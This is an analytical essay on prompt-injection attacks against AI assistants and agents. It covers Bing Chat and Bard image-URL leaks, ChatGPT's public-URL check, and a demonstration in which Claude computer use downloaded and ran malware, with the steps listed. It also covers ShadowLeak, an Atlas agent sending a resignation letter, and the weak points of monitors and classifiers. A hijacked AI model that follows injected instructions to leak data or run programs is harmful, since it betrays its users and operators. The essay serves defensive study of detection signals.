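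The domain check is the simplest, and it would have been enough for Bing Chat. It missed the Bard leak because it covers only who owns the destination, and a company's domain can host services that outsiders can use. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes another failure of trust in a domain. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data through a Microsoft domain that its content security policy allowed. In January 2026, Willison wrote about a similar flaw in the email assistant Superhuman, whose policy allowed a Google domain. In a demonstration, that flaw exposed the contents of dozens of sensitive emails.

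Checking a web address for session data tests more directly for the leak itself, but the software has to recognise the data in whatever form the model wrote it. The plain words in Bard's address are easy to match. The base64 in Bing Chat's has to be decoded first, and a summary in new wording may not match anything even after decoding.

The third check avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require interpreting the address. The models built the addresses of Rehberger's images during the conversation, using material from it, so those addresses could not have been on the public web beforehand. The comparison has to cover the whole address, however. If the software ignored everything after the question mark, as it might to cope with tracking codes, it would discard the part that contained the stolen data.

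The third check would wrongly flag a picture that the chatbot has just created, because its address is new too. A service could exempt the place where it stores its own pictures, provided outsiders cannot receive data there. This partly restores the domain check, but with a much shorter list of allowed places than "anything belonging to Google".

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

The third check comes from OpenAI, which was slow to adopt it. Rehberger reported the image leak in ChatGPT in early 2023, at about the time he reported it to Microsoft, and Embrace The Red describes OpenAI as having little interest in fixing it. OpenAI added a first safeguard in December 2023 without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around the safeguard and discovered that OpenAI's iPhone and Mac apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025 and described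 it publicly in January 2026.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT checks a link before loading it. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that goes through the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in its records existed independently of what any user told ChatGPT, so it is much less likely to contain that user's private data, and ChatGPT can load it automatically. If the exact address isn't there, the system either prompts the model to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

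OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may forward a request to another site, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people might learn to click through the warnings.

In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) described the same safeguard slightly differently, as detecting when something the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. That sounds more like the second check in the table. The two descriptions are consistent if OpenAI uses the public record to see whether an address is new because it can't easily tell whether the address contains private data, and an address that did would be new. OpenAI adds that in most of the attacks it knows of, the model refuses to send the data, so the check matters in the remaining cases.

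OpenAI promises only that the safeguard prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page with a public address may still mislead the user, try to manipulate them, or contain injected text. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, also acknowledges that small amounts of information can leak even when every address is public. Rehberger still regards the check as a significant improvement, but he also worries that, as is common in a large company, some developers may not know it exists and will build a feature without it. The iPhone and Mac apps had already shown how that can happen.

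He also believes that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it in. This seems sensible, since people paste in private links that no crawler has seen and would be annoyed if ChatGPT refused them. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's web fetch tool. According to Willison, Claude may open only the exact addresses that the user has entered or that its search tool has returned. Willison admired the design, but in 2026 he reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in it.

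Microsoft and Google were better placed than anyone to build such a check in 2023, because each already ran a search engine with an enormous record of public addresses. Rehberger speculated that year that OpenAI might be looking up images in Bing's index. It would be harsh to blame either company for not having a safeguard that OpenAI took almost three more years to describe. But the evidence the check relies on was available before either leak, when Microsoft and Google could have seen that the model was about to request an address that had never existed before.

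OpenAI has since added an option that doesn't depend on judging addresses one at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting for people at unusually high risk that limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that injected text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect the answer. The setting targets the last stage of a leak, and OpenAI says some risk may remain even there, for example through connected apps. Users also lose a lot by turning it on, including all of ChatGPT's agent mode.

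## Signals in the actions when Claude's computer use ran malware

In the image leaks, the model only wrote an address, which the user's browser then loaded. Computer use lets Claude operate a whole desktop, so injected text can trigger any action the desktop allows. Anthropic released it as a public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024), and Rehberger's malware demonstration was public by 25 October. Such an agent also leaves more evidence than an assistant does, because it has to request each click and command before it is carried out.

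### Screenshot, action, new screenshot

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, Claude operates a computer only through the developer's own program. The program sends Claude the user's task, and Claude replies with an action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing text. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, and Claude uses the new screenshot to choose the next action. This loop continues without further input from the user until Claude replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds. Developers often add a second tool, bash, which runs typed commands on the machine.

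A click that Claude requests is only text until the developer's program carries it out, so that program is the natural place to pause it.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook, because Claude sees a series of still pictures and can miss a notification that appears between two of them. Anthropic trained it to use computers on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude succeeded 14.9% of the time, while people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the launch, reports 22% when Claude was allowed more steps. A system that fails most of its tasks will often behave oddly without any attacker, which makes odd behaviour harder to interpret.

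Willison (2024) described Anthropic's demonstration version on launch day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. It runs a small Linux desktop in a container, which isolates the programs inside it from the rest of the computer. The user sees a chat panel beside the desktop and can follow both what Claude writes and what it does.

### What Anthropic warned of at launch

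Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern in its launch post, because Claude would be looking at screenshots of computers connected to the internet. Willison noticed that the documentation and the demo's instructions both had a big red "Caution" box warning that Claude might follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

Anthropic recommended four precautions in the model card:

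- run Claude on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one
- limit its access to sensitive data
- restrict its internet access to the domains it needs
- keep a person in the loop for sensitive tasks.

The first two precautions limit the damage from a hijack but don't prevent it. The malware still ran when Rehberger attacked the demonstration version, though there was presumably little there worth stealing. A list of permitted domains would have stopped the attack at the first step, since his page would almost certainly not have been on it. If the restriction had covered the whole machine, not just the browser, it would also have blocked the malware's connection to his server. But such a list severely restricts an agent meant to look things up on the open web.

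How much a human reviewer helps depends on what the software asks them to confirm. The current version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises asking a person to confirm decisions with "meaningful real-world consequences", and its examples of tasks that need consent are accepting cookies, completing financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service. Running an unknown program surely has such consequences, but a developer who built confirmation prompts from the examples alone would omit it.

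Anthropic had also trained the new model to resist prompt injection. However, the model card defines the attack as the work of "a malicious user" and describes the improvement as better recognition of hostile prompts from users, which are direct attacks. The four precautions probably did more than the training to protect against attacks from web pages.

### Six events in the log

Rehberger set up a command-and-control server, a computer from which an attacker sends orders to infected machines. He also prepared a program that would connect a machine to this server, and a web page with injected text that led to the program. Unlike the text on Greshake's Bing Chat page, this text was in plain view, and the page presented the program as a support tool. Embrace The Red reports what Claude then did:

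1. It opened the page in Firefox.
2. It clicked the download link, and the browser saved the file.
3. It didn't find the file where it first looked, so it ran a command to search for it.
4. It changed the file's permissions so that Linux would run it as a program.
5. It ran the program.
6. The machine connected to Rehberger's server, and he could then run commands on it from a distance.

The table gives what each party could have seen, assuming that the operator logged Claude's actions.

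| Event | A watching user | The operator's logs | Anthropic | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the page | The page and its text | The address, and a screenshot if the operator kept it | The request and the screenshot | Any visit to a page |
| Clicks the link | The click and probably a download notice | A pair of coordinates, and a screenshot if kept | The coordinates and the screenshots | Fetching a form or report |
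| Searches for the file | The command in the chat panel | The command and its result | The command and its result | Finding any mislaid file |
| Makes it executable | The command in the chat panel | The command and its result | The command and its result | Installing software on request |
| Runs it | The command in the chat panel | The command and its result | The command and its result | Starting a program on request |
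| Machine connects to the server | Probably nothing | An entry in a network log, if there is one | Probably nothing | A program checking for updates |

The click is the hardest of Claude's own actions to interpret afterwards. Claude requests a click by giving two screen coordinates, and Anthropic's sample logging code records the action, its details and the result. Without the matching screenshot, a reader can't tell from this log whether Claude clicked a download link or a cancel button. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends keeping a screenshot of every step. The commands are much easier to interpret because the log contains their text, so the record becomes clearer from the third event onwards.

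The log may not show the connection to the server, because the program made it without any request from Claude. Even a complete record of Claude's actions would show the program starting and nothing after it. To see the connection, an operator would also need a record of the machine's network traffic.

The last chance to stop the attack was just before the program started. Until then, the malware was only a file that anyone could have deleted. Stopping Claude at the click, the search, the permission change or the launch would have prevented the harm. The image leaks, by contrast, gave the user no time to intervene.

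A screenshot in Willison's post about the demonstration shows the commands for finding the file and making it executable in the left half of the screen, next to the page in Firefox. A user at the keyboard could have read them as they appeared, and would probably have had some time to react because computer use was slow in 2024. But the user would have had to know what a change of permissions meant, and to be watching, since the loop didn't wait for approval. Requiring approval is only a partial solution, since InfoQ (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission prompts.

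### Visiting a page does not call for running a program

Claude did most of the same things for legitimate reasons in the same week. On launch day, Willison had it install ffmpeg, a program for processing video and sound, and compile and run two small C programs. A rule against new software would have interrupted all of this. Willison had asked for these actions, whereas Rehberger's demonstration only required the user to ask Claude to visit a page.

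The strength of the signal therefore depends on the request. Suppose users ask Claude to install software, and it runs a new program in 950 of 1,000 ordinary sessions and 990 of 1,000 hijacked ones. Running a new program is then almost no evidence of a hijack. Now suppose users only ask Claude to look at a page, and it runs a new program in 2 of 1,000 ordinary sessions and 500 of 1,000 hijacked ones. Running a new program is then 250 times as common in hijacked sessions. These numbers are invented, but realistic ones would probably still show a difference between the two requests.

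Checking whether Claude's actions match the task requires knowing what the user asked for. The user knows this best, the operator's program has the request in writing, and Anthropic receives it with the screenshots. Antivirus software on the machine could detect a new program starting, but it would normally have no information about whether anyone wanted the program.

The mismatch grew during the run. Opening the page was what the user wanted. The download was doubtful, although some people who ask for a page do want the file on it. The search looked like ordinary persistence, and Anthropic had seen the model correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle. The permission change, which came before the last checkpoint, was the first step that was hard to explain, because reading a page or saving a document doesn't require one.

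Some mismatches have nothing to do with an attack. While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude broke off from a coding task and started looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Another time, it accidentally stopped a screen recording, and all the footage was lost. The documentation still warns that Claude may "take unexpected actions to solve problems". Anthropic has also described cases in which its coding agent was overeager and took initiative the user hadn't intended.

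A mismatch between an agent's action and its task is good evidence that the agent has left the task, but weaker evidence of an attacker. A check also has to account for the harm the action could do. Installing an unfamiliar code library is closer to a coding task than looking at photographs is, but it could do far more harm.

Claude's actions are harder to check against a loosely worded request. Anthropic gives an example from its own tests in the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model. The user asked Claude to check a website and tell them what it recommended. The site's directions led Claude to copy a private cookie, a piece of data that websites use to recognise a visitor, into the attacker's page. The user had asked Claude only to report the recommendations, but a careless check might have passed this action because it was related to them.

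Even that distinction disappears if a user tells Claude to follow the setup guide on a page, because the page's instructions are then part of the task, and the task may be to run a program. The check would have to determine whether this particular program belongs in the guide, which the user may not know.

Anthropic's coding agent now automatically treats a mismatch between Claude's actions and the user's task as a warning signal. In a setting called auto mode, one layer scans what Claude reads for injected text. According to Anthropic, a second layer checks what Claude does and is meant to block dangerous actions that don't match the user's intentions, while allowing the rest without asking the user for approval.

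### An objection followed by the same outcome

In Rehberger's first attempts, Claude objected to one form of download as potentially dangerous, but it later accepted a plainer one.

In both cases the result was an unknown program on the machine, which is what made the download dangerous. An objection followed by that result is worth flagging even if each step looks acceptable by itself, because the model had already identified a danger and nothing had since removed it.

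A model's objection alone is weak evidence of an attack, because models also refuse harmless requests. According to Anthropic's model card, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 5.3% of the harmless prompts in a collection of real conversations and 4.3% of those in a set designed to expose needless refusals. These were chat prompts, and the rate for computer tasks may have been quite different. Still, an operator who stopped every session after a refusal would probably stop many harmless ones.

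The sequence of actions is more informative, because when Claude refuses something harmless and later does it, the user has usually stepped in to explain or give permission. In a hijacked session, Claude can bring about the result it refused without any new message from the user. A monitoring program could look for cases where Claude objects to a result and a later action brings it about with no user message in between. The program would have to record the result Claude objected to, such as "unknown program reaches the machine", and not just the command Claude refused.

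This signal can resemble the harmless behavior of trying another way after hitting an obstacle, which is often what users want. For example, an agent that can't open a file in one program may reasonably try another. But a safety objection is a different kind of obstacle from a failed click, and the two should be logged separately.

As with Bard, a victim would have encountered only the finished version of Rehberger's attack, and so might never have seen Claude object. Anthropic was better placed to notice the pattern because every attempt had gone through its service. To do so, it would have had to compare sessions and treat an objection to a web page's instructions as a reason to examine that page more closely.

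Objections may also have become harder to see. Many newer Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and any doubts may appear only there. According to Anthropic, the models that support the current computer use tool omit this reasoning by default, so a developer has to request a summary of it.

Even a full view of the reasoning would not settle the matter. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic put clues to a particular answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the clue changed the model's answer. On average, the written reasoning mentioned the clue in only 30% of these cases for one set of questions and 19% for another. Exam questions are very different from web pages, but the result is a good reason not to treat a lack of stated doubts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

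### What Anthropic was watching for

Anthropic's systems processed the screenshots and requested actions as they came in, so the company could in principle have noticed everything up to the launch of the program. It could also have reviewed the screenshots later, since by default it keeps them for up to 30 days to help enforce its usage policy.

That purpose matters because the launch safeguards mainly targeted users who might abuse the tool. The launch post mentions classifiers for deliberate misuse and extra monitoring of activity related to the coming US elections. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the monitoring in more detail in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model summarised each exchange with Claude, and the summaries were then condensed into a report, usually about a single user. Staff reviewed the reports that suggested harm. Combining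 the summaries can reveal a pattern that no single exchange would, such as someone using Claude to click on adverts thousands of times.

Staff compared a sample of summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to use in deciding whether there was harm. Each summary covered the user's intent and any real-world outcomes, the two things needed to check for task mismatch. A summary of Rehberger's run might have listed "visit a page" as the intent and "ran a downloaded program" as the outcome.

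Relying on this has two problems. The summary comes after the exchange, so it would probably have been too late for a hold. The system also looked for harmful users, whom Anthropic could warn or ban, but in a real attack the user would be the victim. A reviewer who saw malware in a report might well have suspected the wrong person. Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had found was a limited amount of advertising spam. Because the monitoring looked for harmful users, that is useful evidence about misuse but weak evidence about how often web pages had hijacked Claude.

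### When the injection classifiers arrived

Anthropic added classifiers for injected text after the demonstration. The model card and the October 2024 launch post describe classifiers only for misuse. The warning Willison quoted on launch day advises developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and doesn't mention scanning for injected text.

The earliest public description of the classifiers seems to be in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). That means they were first deployed either in the four months after computer use launched or on the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. The release notes from October 2024 to January 2026 have no entry for the classifiers, so they don't narrow the date further.

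Anthropic wrote in the card that the classifiers could halt the model partway through a task. It tested them on 176 tasks. Some included on-screen instructions for Claude to download potentially malicious content unrelated to the user's request, much as in Rehberger's demonstration. Together with new training, the classifiers raised the share of attacks prevented from 74% to 88%.

Anthropic has since described the response to an alarm in milder terms. According to its developer documentation from September 2025, a flagged screenshot would make the model ask the user for confirmation before the next action. According to the current version, classifiers scan whatever the tools return, including screenshots. If they find a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it.

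The two descriptions imply different safeguards, though the wording may have changed more than the mechanism. The 2025 version requires a person to answer, while in the current one the check is made by the model, which may already have accepted the injected text and might never involve the user. Still, the question suits Rehberger's case, because Claude would have been looking at an instruction to download a program that the user's own messages had not requested. The scan could also have triggered a warning at the first event, before Claude clicked anything.

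Anthropic said in May 2026 that the classifiers ran automatically only with its official computer use tool, so developers who had defined their own clicking and screenshot tools did not have this protection. Developers can also ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, for example when no person is available to answer questions. Anthropic still recommends the original precautions alongside the classifiers and acknowledges that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

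### A confirmation before each action

The advice on human oversight has become more specific. In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic calls confirmation before irreversible actions the most effective single measure against prompt injection, however well the classifiers perform. Its examples are submitting forms, making purchases, sending messages and modifying data. The list again omits running a downloaded program, but Anthropic adds that an agent that doesn't need to download files for its work shouldn't be able to. That rule would have stopped Rehberger's attack at the second event.

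Claude can now return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the developer's program runs them in order. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multi-step task within one turn, so the program should ask for confirmation before each consequential action. If it asked only once per turn, a person could approve a harmless first click and also allow every action after it.

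Batches also reduce what Claude itself sees. A batch typically ends with a screenshot, so Claude may get no new image until all the actions are finished. A warning that appeared after the first click could disappear before the screenshot is taken. Developers can avoid this by limiting Claude to one action per turn, but this makes the agent slower.

Developers had to write the confirmation step themselves until 7 October 2026, when Anthropic added ready-made classes for computer use to two of its software development kits, according to the release notes. The classes run the loop and call an approval function that the developer supplies. The developer still decides which actions need approval, and whether the person sees enough of the original request to notice when an action doesn't match it.

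The advice to use a separate machine has been harder to follow. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a version that works on the user's Windows or Mac desktop, where it can open files and run developer tools. If malware ran there, it could reach the user's documents instead of a nearly empty container.

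## How the signals changed as assistants gained tools

Bing Chat's phishing attempts showed mainly in its questions and tone, while Claude's malware run left a list of commands. A fair comparison of whether hijacks became easier to notice as assistants gained tools has to leave out some of the most obvious signs in these accounts, which were there only because researchers wanted an audience to see them.

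### Signs meant for an audience

Vice reported a demonstration in which Bing Chat spoke with a pirate accent while it tried to learn the user's name. The accent did nothing to obtain the name, so an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would leave it out. That makes it useless in practice as a warning signal, even though pirate talk is so rare in ordinary chats that it would in theory be an extremely strong one.

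The messages announcing a successful injection in Bing Chat and Bard are also artefacts of the demonstrations. According to Embrace The Red, Bing Chat printed a second message as the leak began. Bard's message ended in the number 10, apparently Rehberger's count of his attempts. Some of the test material was also openly labelled, as the Google Doc in the Bard test was titled "The Bard2000" and the malware file that Claude ran had "demo" in its name.

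Bad spelling is a less obvious example. Greshake and colleagues deliberately kept the grammar and spelling mistakes from the first drafts of their injected text to show how little skill the attacks required. A reviewer who learned from these examples to look for clumsy writing would miss well-written attacks.

One way to sort the signs is by whether an attacker trying to stay hidden would have had a reason to include them. Such an attacker would want the urgency in the gift-card message, which gets people to click, and the two-turn delay before the Bing Chat leak, which makes the cause harder to trace. Claude's search for the missing file is different because nobody planned it.

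The image leaks lose the most warning signals if the artefacts are removed. Without the printed messages, a user would have seen only an unexpected picture, or perhaps a broken one. The malware run loses little more than a revealing file name.

### What the published accounts leave open

None of the early accounts measures how often an attack worked. Greshake and colleagues explain that a success rate is hard to measure in a live conversation because it depends on the user's first question and on whether the manipulation stays convincing through follow-up questions. They also had no control over Bing Chat's settings, so they couldn't guarantee that repeating a test would give the same result.

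Rehberger revised the injected text over his ten tries with Bard, so they don't give a one-in-ten success rate or show how often the tenth version would have worked in other people's conversations. Embrace The Red reports that a web page got Claude to run a command on the first attempt, although getting the malware onto the machine took longer. A video of one successful run doesn't show how often the attack works.

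The accounts mention some setbacks. Greshake and colleagues found that injected text lost much of its effect on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, when the text was inside a larger program. But they and Rehberger chose their examples to show that the attacks were possible. Neither set out to list the products and page designs on which injection failed, or ran matching harmless sessions to see how often the same signs appeared.

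The tests with Bing Chat also used local files instead of pages that the chatbot found by searching. The record therefore contains nothing about signs that might appear in the search itself, such as an obscure new page ranking well for a popular question.

The demonstrations are not independent of one another either. Rehberger demonstrated both image leaks and the malware run, working with Greshake on the Bard leak. The two leaks used the same basic method, so they are weaker evidence about attacks in general than two unrelated discoveries would be. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that even a large collection of attacks may contain one attack many times over, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

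Almost nothing is public about what the vendors recorded. The relevant data passed through Microsoft's, Google's and Anthropic's systems, so the companies could have seen a signal. It is unknown whether they stored the data or whether anything raised an alarm.

Catalogues of AI incidents can fail to distinguish demonstrations from attacks. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* labels a 2026 demonstration by researchers as an "AI Incident" and cites direct harm to developers. An AI system generated both the label and the explanation. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate the number of victims.

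Criminals are nevertheless developing tools for injecting text into AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The demonstrations of 2023 and 2024 include no attacks by criminals, so they can't show which signs criminals would fail to hide.

Hindsight biases the reading of even a perfect log. A reader who knows that Claude is about to run malware will find its search for a file sinister. One remedy is to read the log from the top and write down a judgement at each event before looking at the next. At the third event, a reviewer doing this would know only that an agent had clicked a link and couldn't find what it had downloaded, which is hardly alarming.

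### The cases compared

The table gives the best signal that remains in each early case once the artefacts are gone. It leaves out the injected text, which reached the vendor's system before any other signal appeared.

| Case | Best signal, and its place | Who could see it in time | Innocent look-alike | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat asks for a name | Increasingly personal questions, then a link (behaviour) | The user and Microsoft | A chatty assistant | The user's click |
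| Bing Chat offers a gift card | Pressure, with a link that names Amazon but leads elsewhere (behaviour) | The user and Microsoft | A real promotion run through another company's site | Typing the password |
| Bing Chat adds further reading | A link missing from the search results (behaviour) | Microsoft | An advert, or a link from the open page | The user's click |
| Bing Chat leaks a secret | An unknown domain and encoded session data (outgoing request) | Microsoft | An outside picture with a tracking code | Just before the answer appears |
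| Bard leaks a conversation | Twenty words of the conversation in an address (outgoing request) | Google | A map or search address containing the user's words | Just before the answer appears |
| Claude runs malware | A permission change and a program launch after a request to visit a page (action on the machine) | A watching user, the operator and Anthropic | Installing software on request | Just before the program starts |

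The best evidence shifted from the chatbot's behaviour to its outgoing requests, and then to its actions on a machine. The user could have used that evidence at first, but not in the further-reading case or either image leak, and then could have again in the malware run.

### The user's decision and the agent's steps

An assistant that can only write text needs someone else to click links. In the phishing tests, this made the user the last checkpoint, though nobody had designed it that way. Anything the user had to do for the attack to work had to appear on screen as text, and the user could take as long as they liked to consider it. This protection was weak because the user often lacked the information to judge a link.

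The image leaks needed no decision from the user, even though neither chatbot could run anything on the user's computer. Bard's access to documents and email gave an attacker more to steal, but it didn't make the leak faster, since Bing Chat leaked data just as quickly without that access.

Claude's computer use was far more powerful than either chatbot, yet its malware run could have been easier to stop. Refusing any one of the four actions that Claude requested after opening the page would have prevented the harm. In the image leaks, the image address already contained the stolen data when it arrived, so the user had no chance to intervene. The user's chance to intervene therefore didn't shrink steadily as the systems became more capable.

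Several stopping points can stop many more attacks than one. If a check detects an attack 30% of the time when it examines an action, it stops 30% of attacks when there is one action to examine. With four actions and independent examinations, it stops 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real checks are rarely that independent, because a person who doesn't understand the permission change may not understand the launch either. False alarms also accumulate over the steps.

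The agent's log is also more definite than a conversation. People can disagree about whether Bing Chat took too much interest in a user's job, but software can check whether Claude ran a downloaded program or which destinations appear in a network log. It can then compare these facts with the user's request and use them as a reason to pause.

This helps the operator and the vendor more than the user. A user who reads every sentence of a short chat may not read every command in a long task, and computer use ran commands without waiting for the user to read them. Greshake and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that nobody could rely on users to follow each small operation diligently. The user no longer made a decision that the attack had once depended on. A developer could restore such a decision at points in the agent's work, but had to choose to do so.

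### Nothing unusual about the login

Banks and email providers have long looked for signs that a stranger has taken over an account, such as a login from a new device or a distant country, a sudden password change or a new recovery address. The early hijacks showed none of these signs because each ran inside a legitimate session. A fraud check would have correctly confirmed that the right person was logged in on the right device.

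Later agents have the same property, in some cases by design. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, as clicking and typing inside the user's browser "just as you would". In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, examined seven browsers with built-in AI. They found that the AI in every one could see pages as they appear to the logged-in user, though in Atlas the user first had to switch the agent to a logged-in mode. To a website, a request from such an agent may look much like one from the account's owner.

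A clean login record should therefore not reassure anyone. As an invented example, say 98% of ordinary sessions and 100% of hijacked ones involve no new device. The absence of a new device is then only 1.02 times as common in hijacked sessions, so it is practically no evidence either way.

Signs of account takeover may still turn up later. If the gift-card attack had been real, the attacker would have obtained a password and might have used it from another computer. That login could look very suspicious, but it would come after the last checkpoint of the hijack. It would mainly give investigators a starting point for working backwards. An investigator who found no phishing email might not otherwise think to check what the user's AI assistant had been reading the day before.

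### Injected text that reads like office mail

More recent attacks show fewer warning signs like the hidden text in the Bing Chat tests. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such instructions, attackers began to place the instructions in a believable scenario.

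Many security products filter what an agent reads to separate hostile text from harmless text. According to OpenAI, these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

OpenAI gives no figures for this, and it has built its product around a different kind of check. The early record suggests the change was gradual. Rehberger wrote his Google Doc for Bard as if it came from a legal department, and he found the page that finally worked on Claude by asking how attackers trick ordinary people. But OpenAI's example is noticeably harder to spot than either.

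One example is a 2025 email that looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a company reorganisation. Most of it is tasks an office worker might well receive. It was meant to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the user's inbox and send them to an outside service. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source that might cover their process for new employees.

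That success rate applies to a single request, which was very favorable to the attack. A user who asked only how many emails had arrived might have been much safer. Still, the early accounts lack this sort of measurement, and it shows that the same email can fail in one session and succeed in the next.

The case appears to be ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware reported to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August (SecurityWeek, *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*), and Radware published its findings on 18 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*).

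ShadowLeak differs from the image leaks in who could have seen the outgoing request. With Bing Chat and Bard, the user's browser fetched the images, so an employer's network log might at least have recorded a domain. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent the request from OpenAI's own servers, not through the user's computer or the employer's network, so OpenAI was the only defender that could see the data leave. Giving an agent tools creates more evidence, but one company may hold all of it.

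Two signals remained. The first was that the email, according to SecurityWeek, assured the recipient's AI assistant that it had permission for the task. People don't normally authorise a colleague's software by emailing the colleague, though this may become less odd as offices get used to assistants. The second was that personal information was being sent to a third party. This can be innocent, and OpenAI gives the example on a help page of a link to a car search that reveals that the user lives in London. But an employee's home address going to an unfamiliar service is much harder to explain, especially when the user has asked only for research.

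OpenAI puts less effort into detecting deception and more into limiting the damage it can do. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds instead of expecting perfect judgement. OpenAI also borrows two terms from security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger. ChatGPT guards this kind of sink by checking outgoing web addresses.

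A check at the sink, the point where the assistant sends data or takes an action, can work even if the injected text is completely convincing. Such a check also fits the early cases, where the contents of Bard's image address and Claude running the file it had downloaded were better evidence than the wording of the document or the page.

### How much the user's request leaves open

Software that checks an agent's risky actions still has to decide whether the user wanted them. OpenAI described a case in December 2025 where this was easy to decide. A user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent found an email in the user's inbox that contained injected text, and it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

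OpenAI had found this attack with an automated attacker, a language model it trained to look for injections by trying them on a simulated agent and learning from the results. Its attacks can lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, which would produce a very long log. But in this example, anyone who compared the request with the letter would notice the problem at once. Almost no harmless session would contain the same combination of request and letter.

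The last checkpoint came just before the agent sent the letter. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, and it advises users to read these requests carefully. It also advises against broad instructions that let an agent take whatever action is needed, because hidden content can then influence the agent more easily.

Narrow instructions also make a task mismatch easier to detect. A request for an out-of-office reply clearly doesn't cover a resignation. But a request to deal with the morning's email could cover nearly anything, including a reply to the chief executive, so a reviewer would have to judge the resignation letter by its content alone. The ShadowLeak request, to look for information about new employees, falls between these two because it gives an agent a reason to open many emails and websites, but not to hand out somebody's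 address.

### Agents that carry text between websites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied a mismatch that the user may be unable to see. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. If a bank's site and an attacker's site are open in the same browser, the attacker's page can't read the bank balance. But an AI agent in the browser may be able to see both sites, because users want help with tasks that involve more than one.

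Four of the seven products read content that a page had embedded from a different site: Atlas in agent mode, Google's Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. A malicious page that hijacks such an agent can use it to get content that the browser would have refused to give the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this data theft on Atlas. For the other three, they found the necessary conditions but no injection that worked.

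In the researchers' basic test, the user asked the agent to do what a page instructed. The researchers were not trying to write a sophisticated injection. Atlas followed the instructions in agent mode, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The test measured how willing an agent was to follow a page's instructions, but the user had already asked it to do so. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete injection attack.

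The signal in the data theft is that the agent copies text from one website into a form on another. The destination belongs to a page that the user chose to open, so, as in Bard's case, a reviewer with only a list of domains would see nothing strange. Copying between sites is also a large part of what makes these agents useful. For example, a user might ask one to copy a flight number from an email into a taxi company's booking form.

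*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser's surroundings into zones of trust: the chat, the servers that run the model, each separate website and the wider internet. In these terms, a warning signal can be text that moves into a zone when the user's request doesn't call for it. To detect this, the software has to track where the text came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers keep such a record for everything an agent reads.

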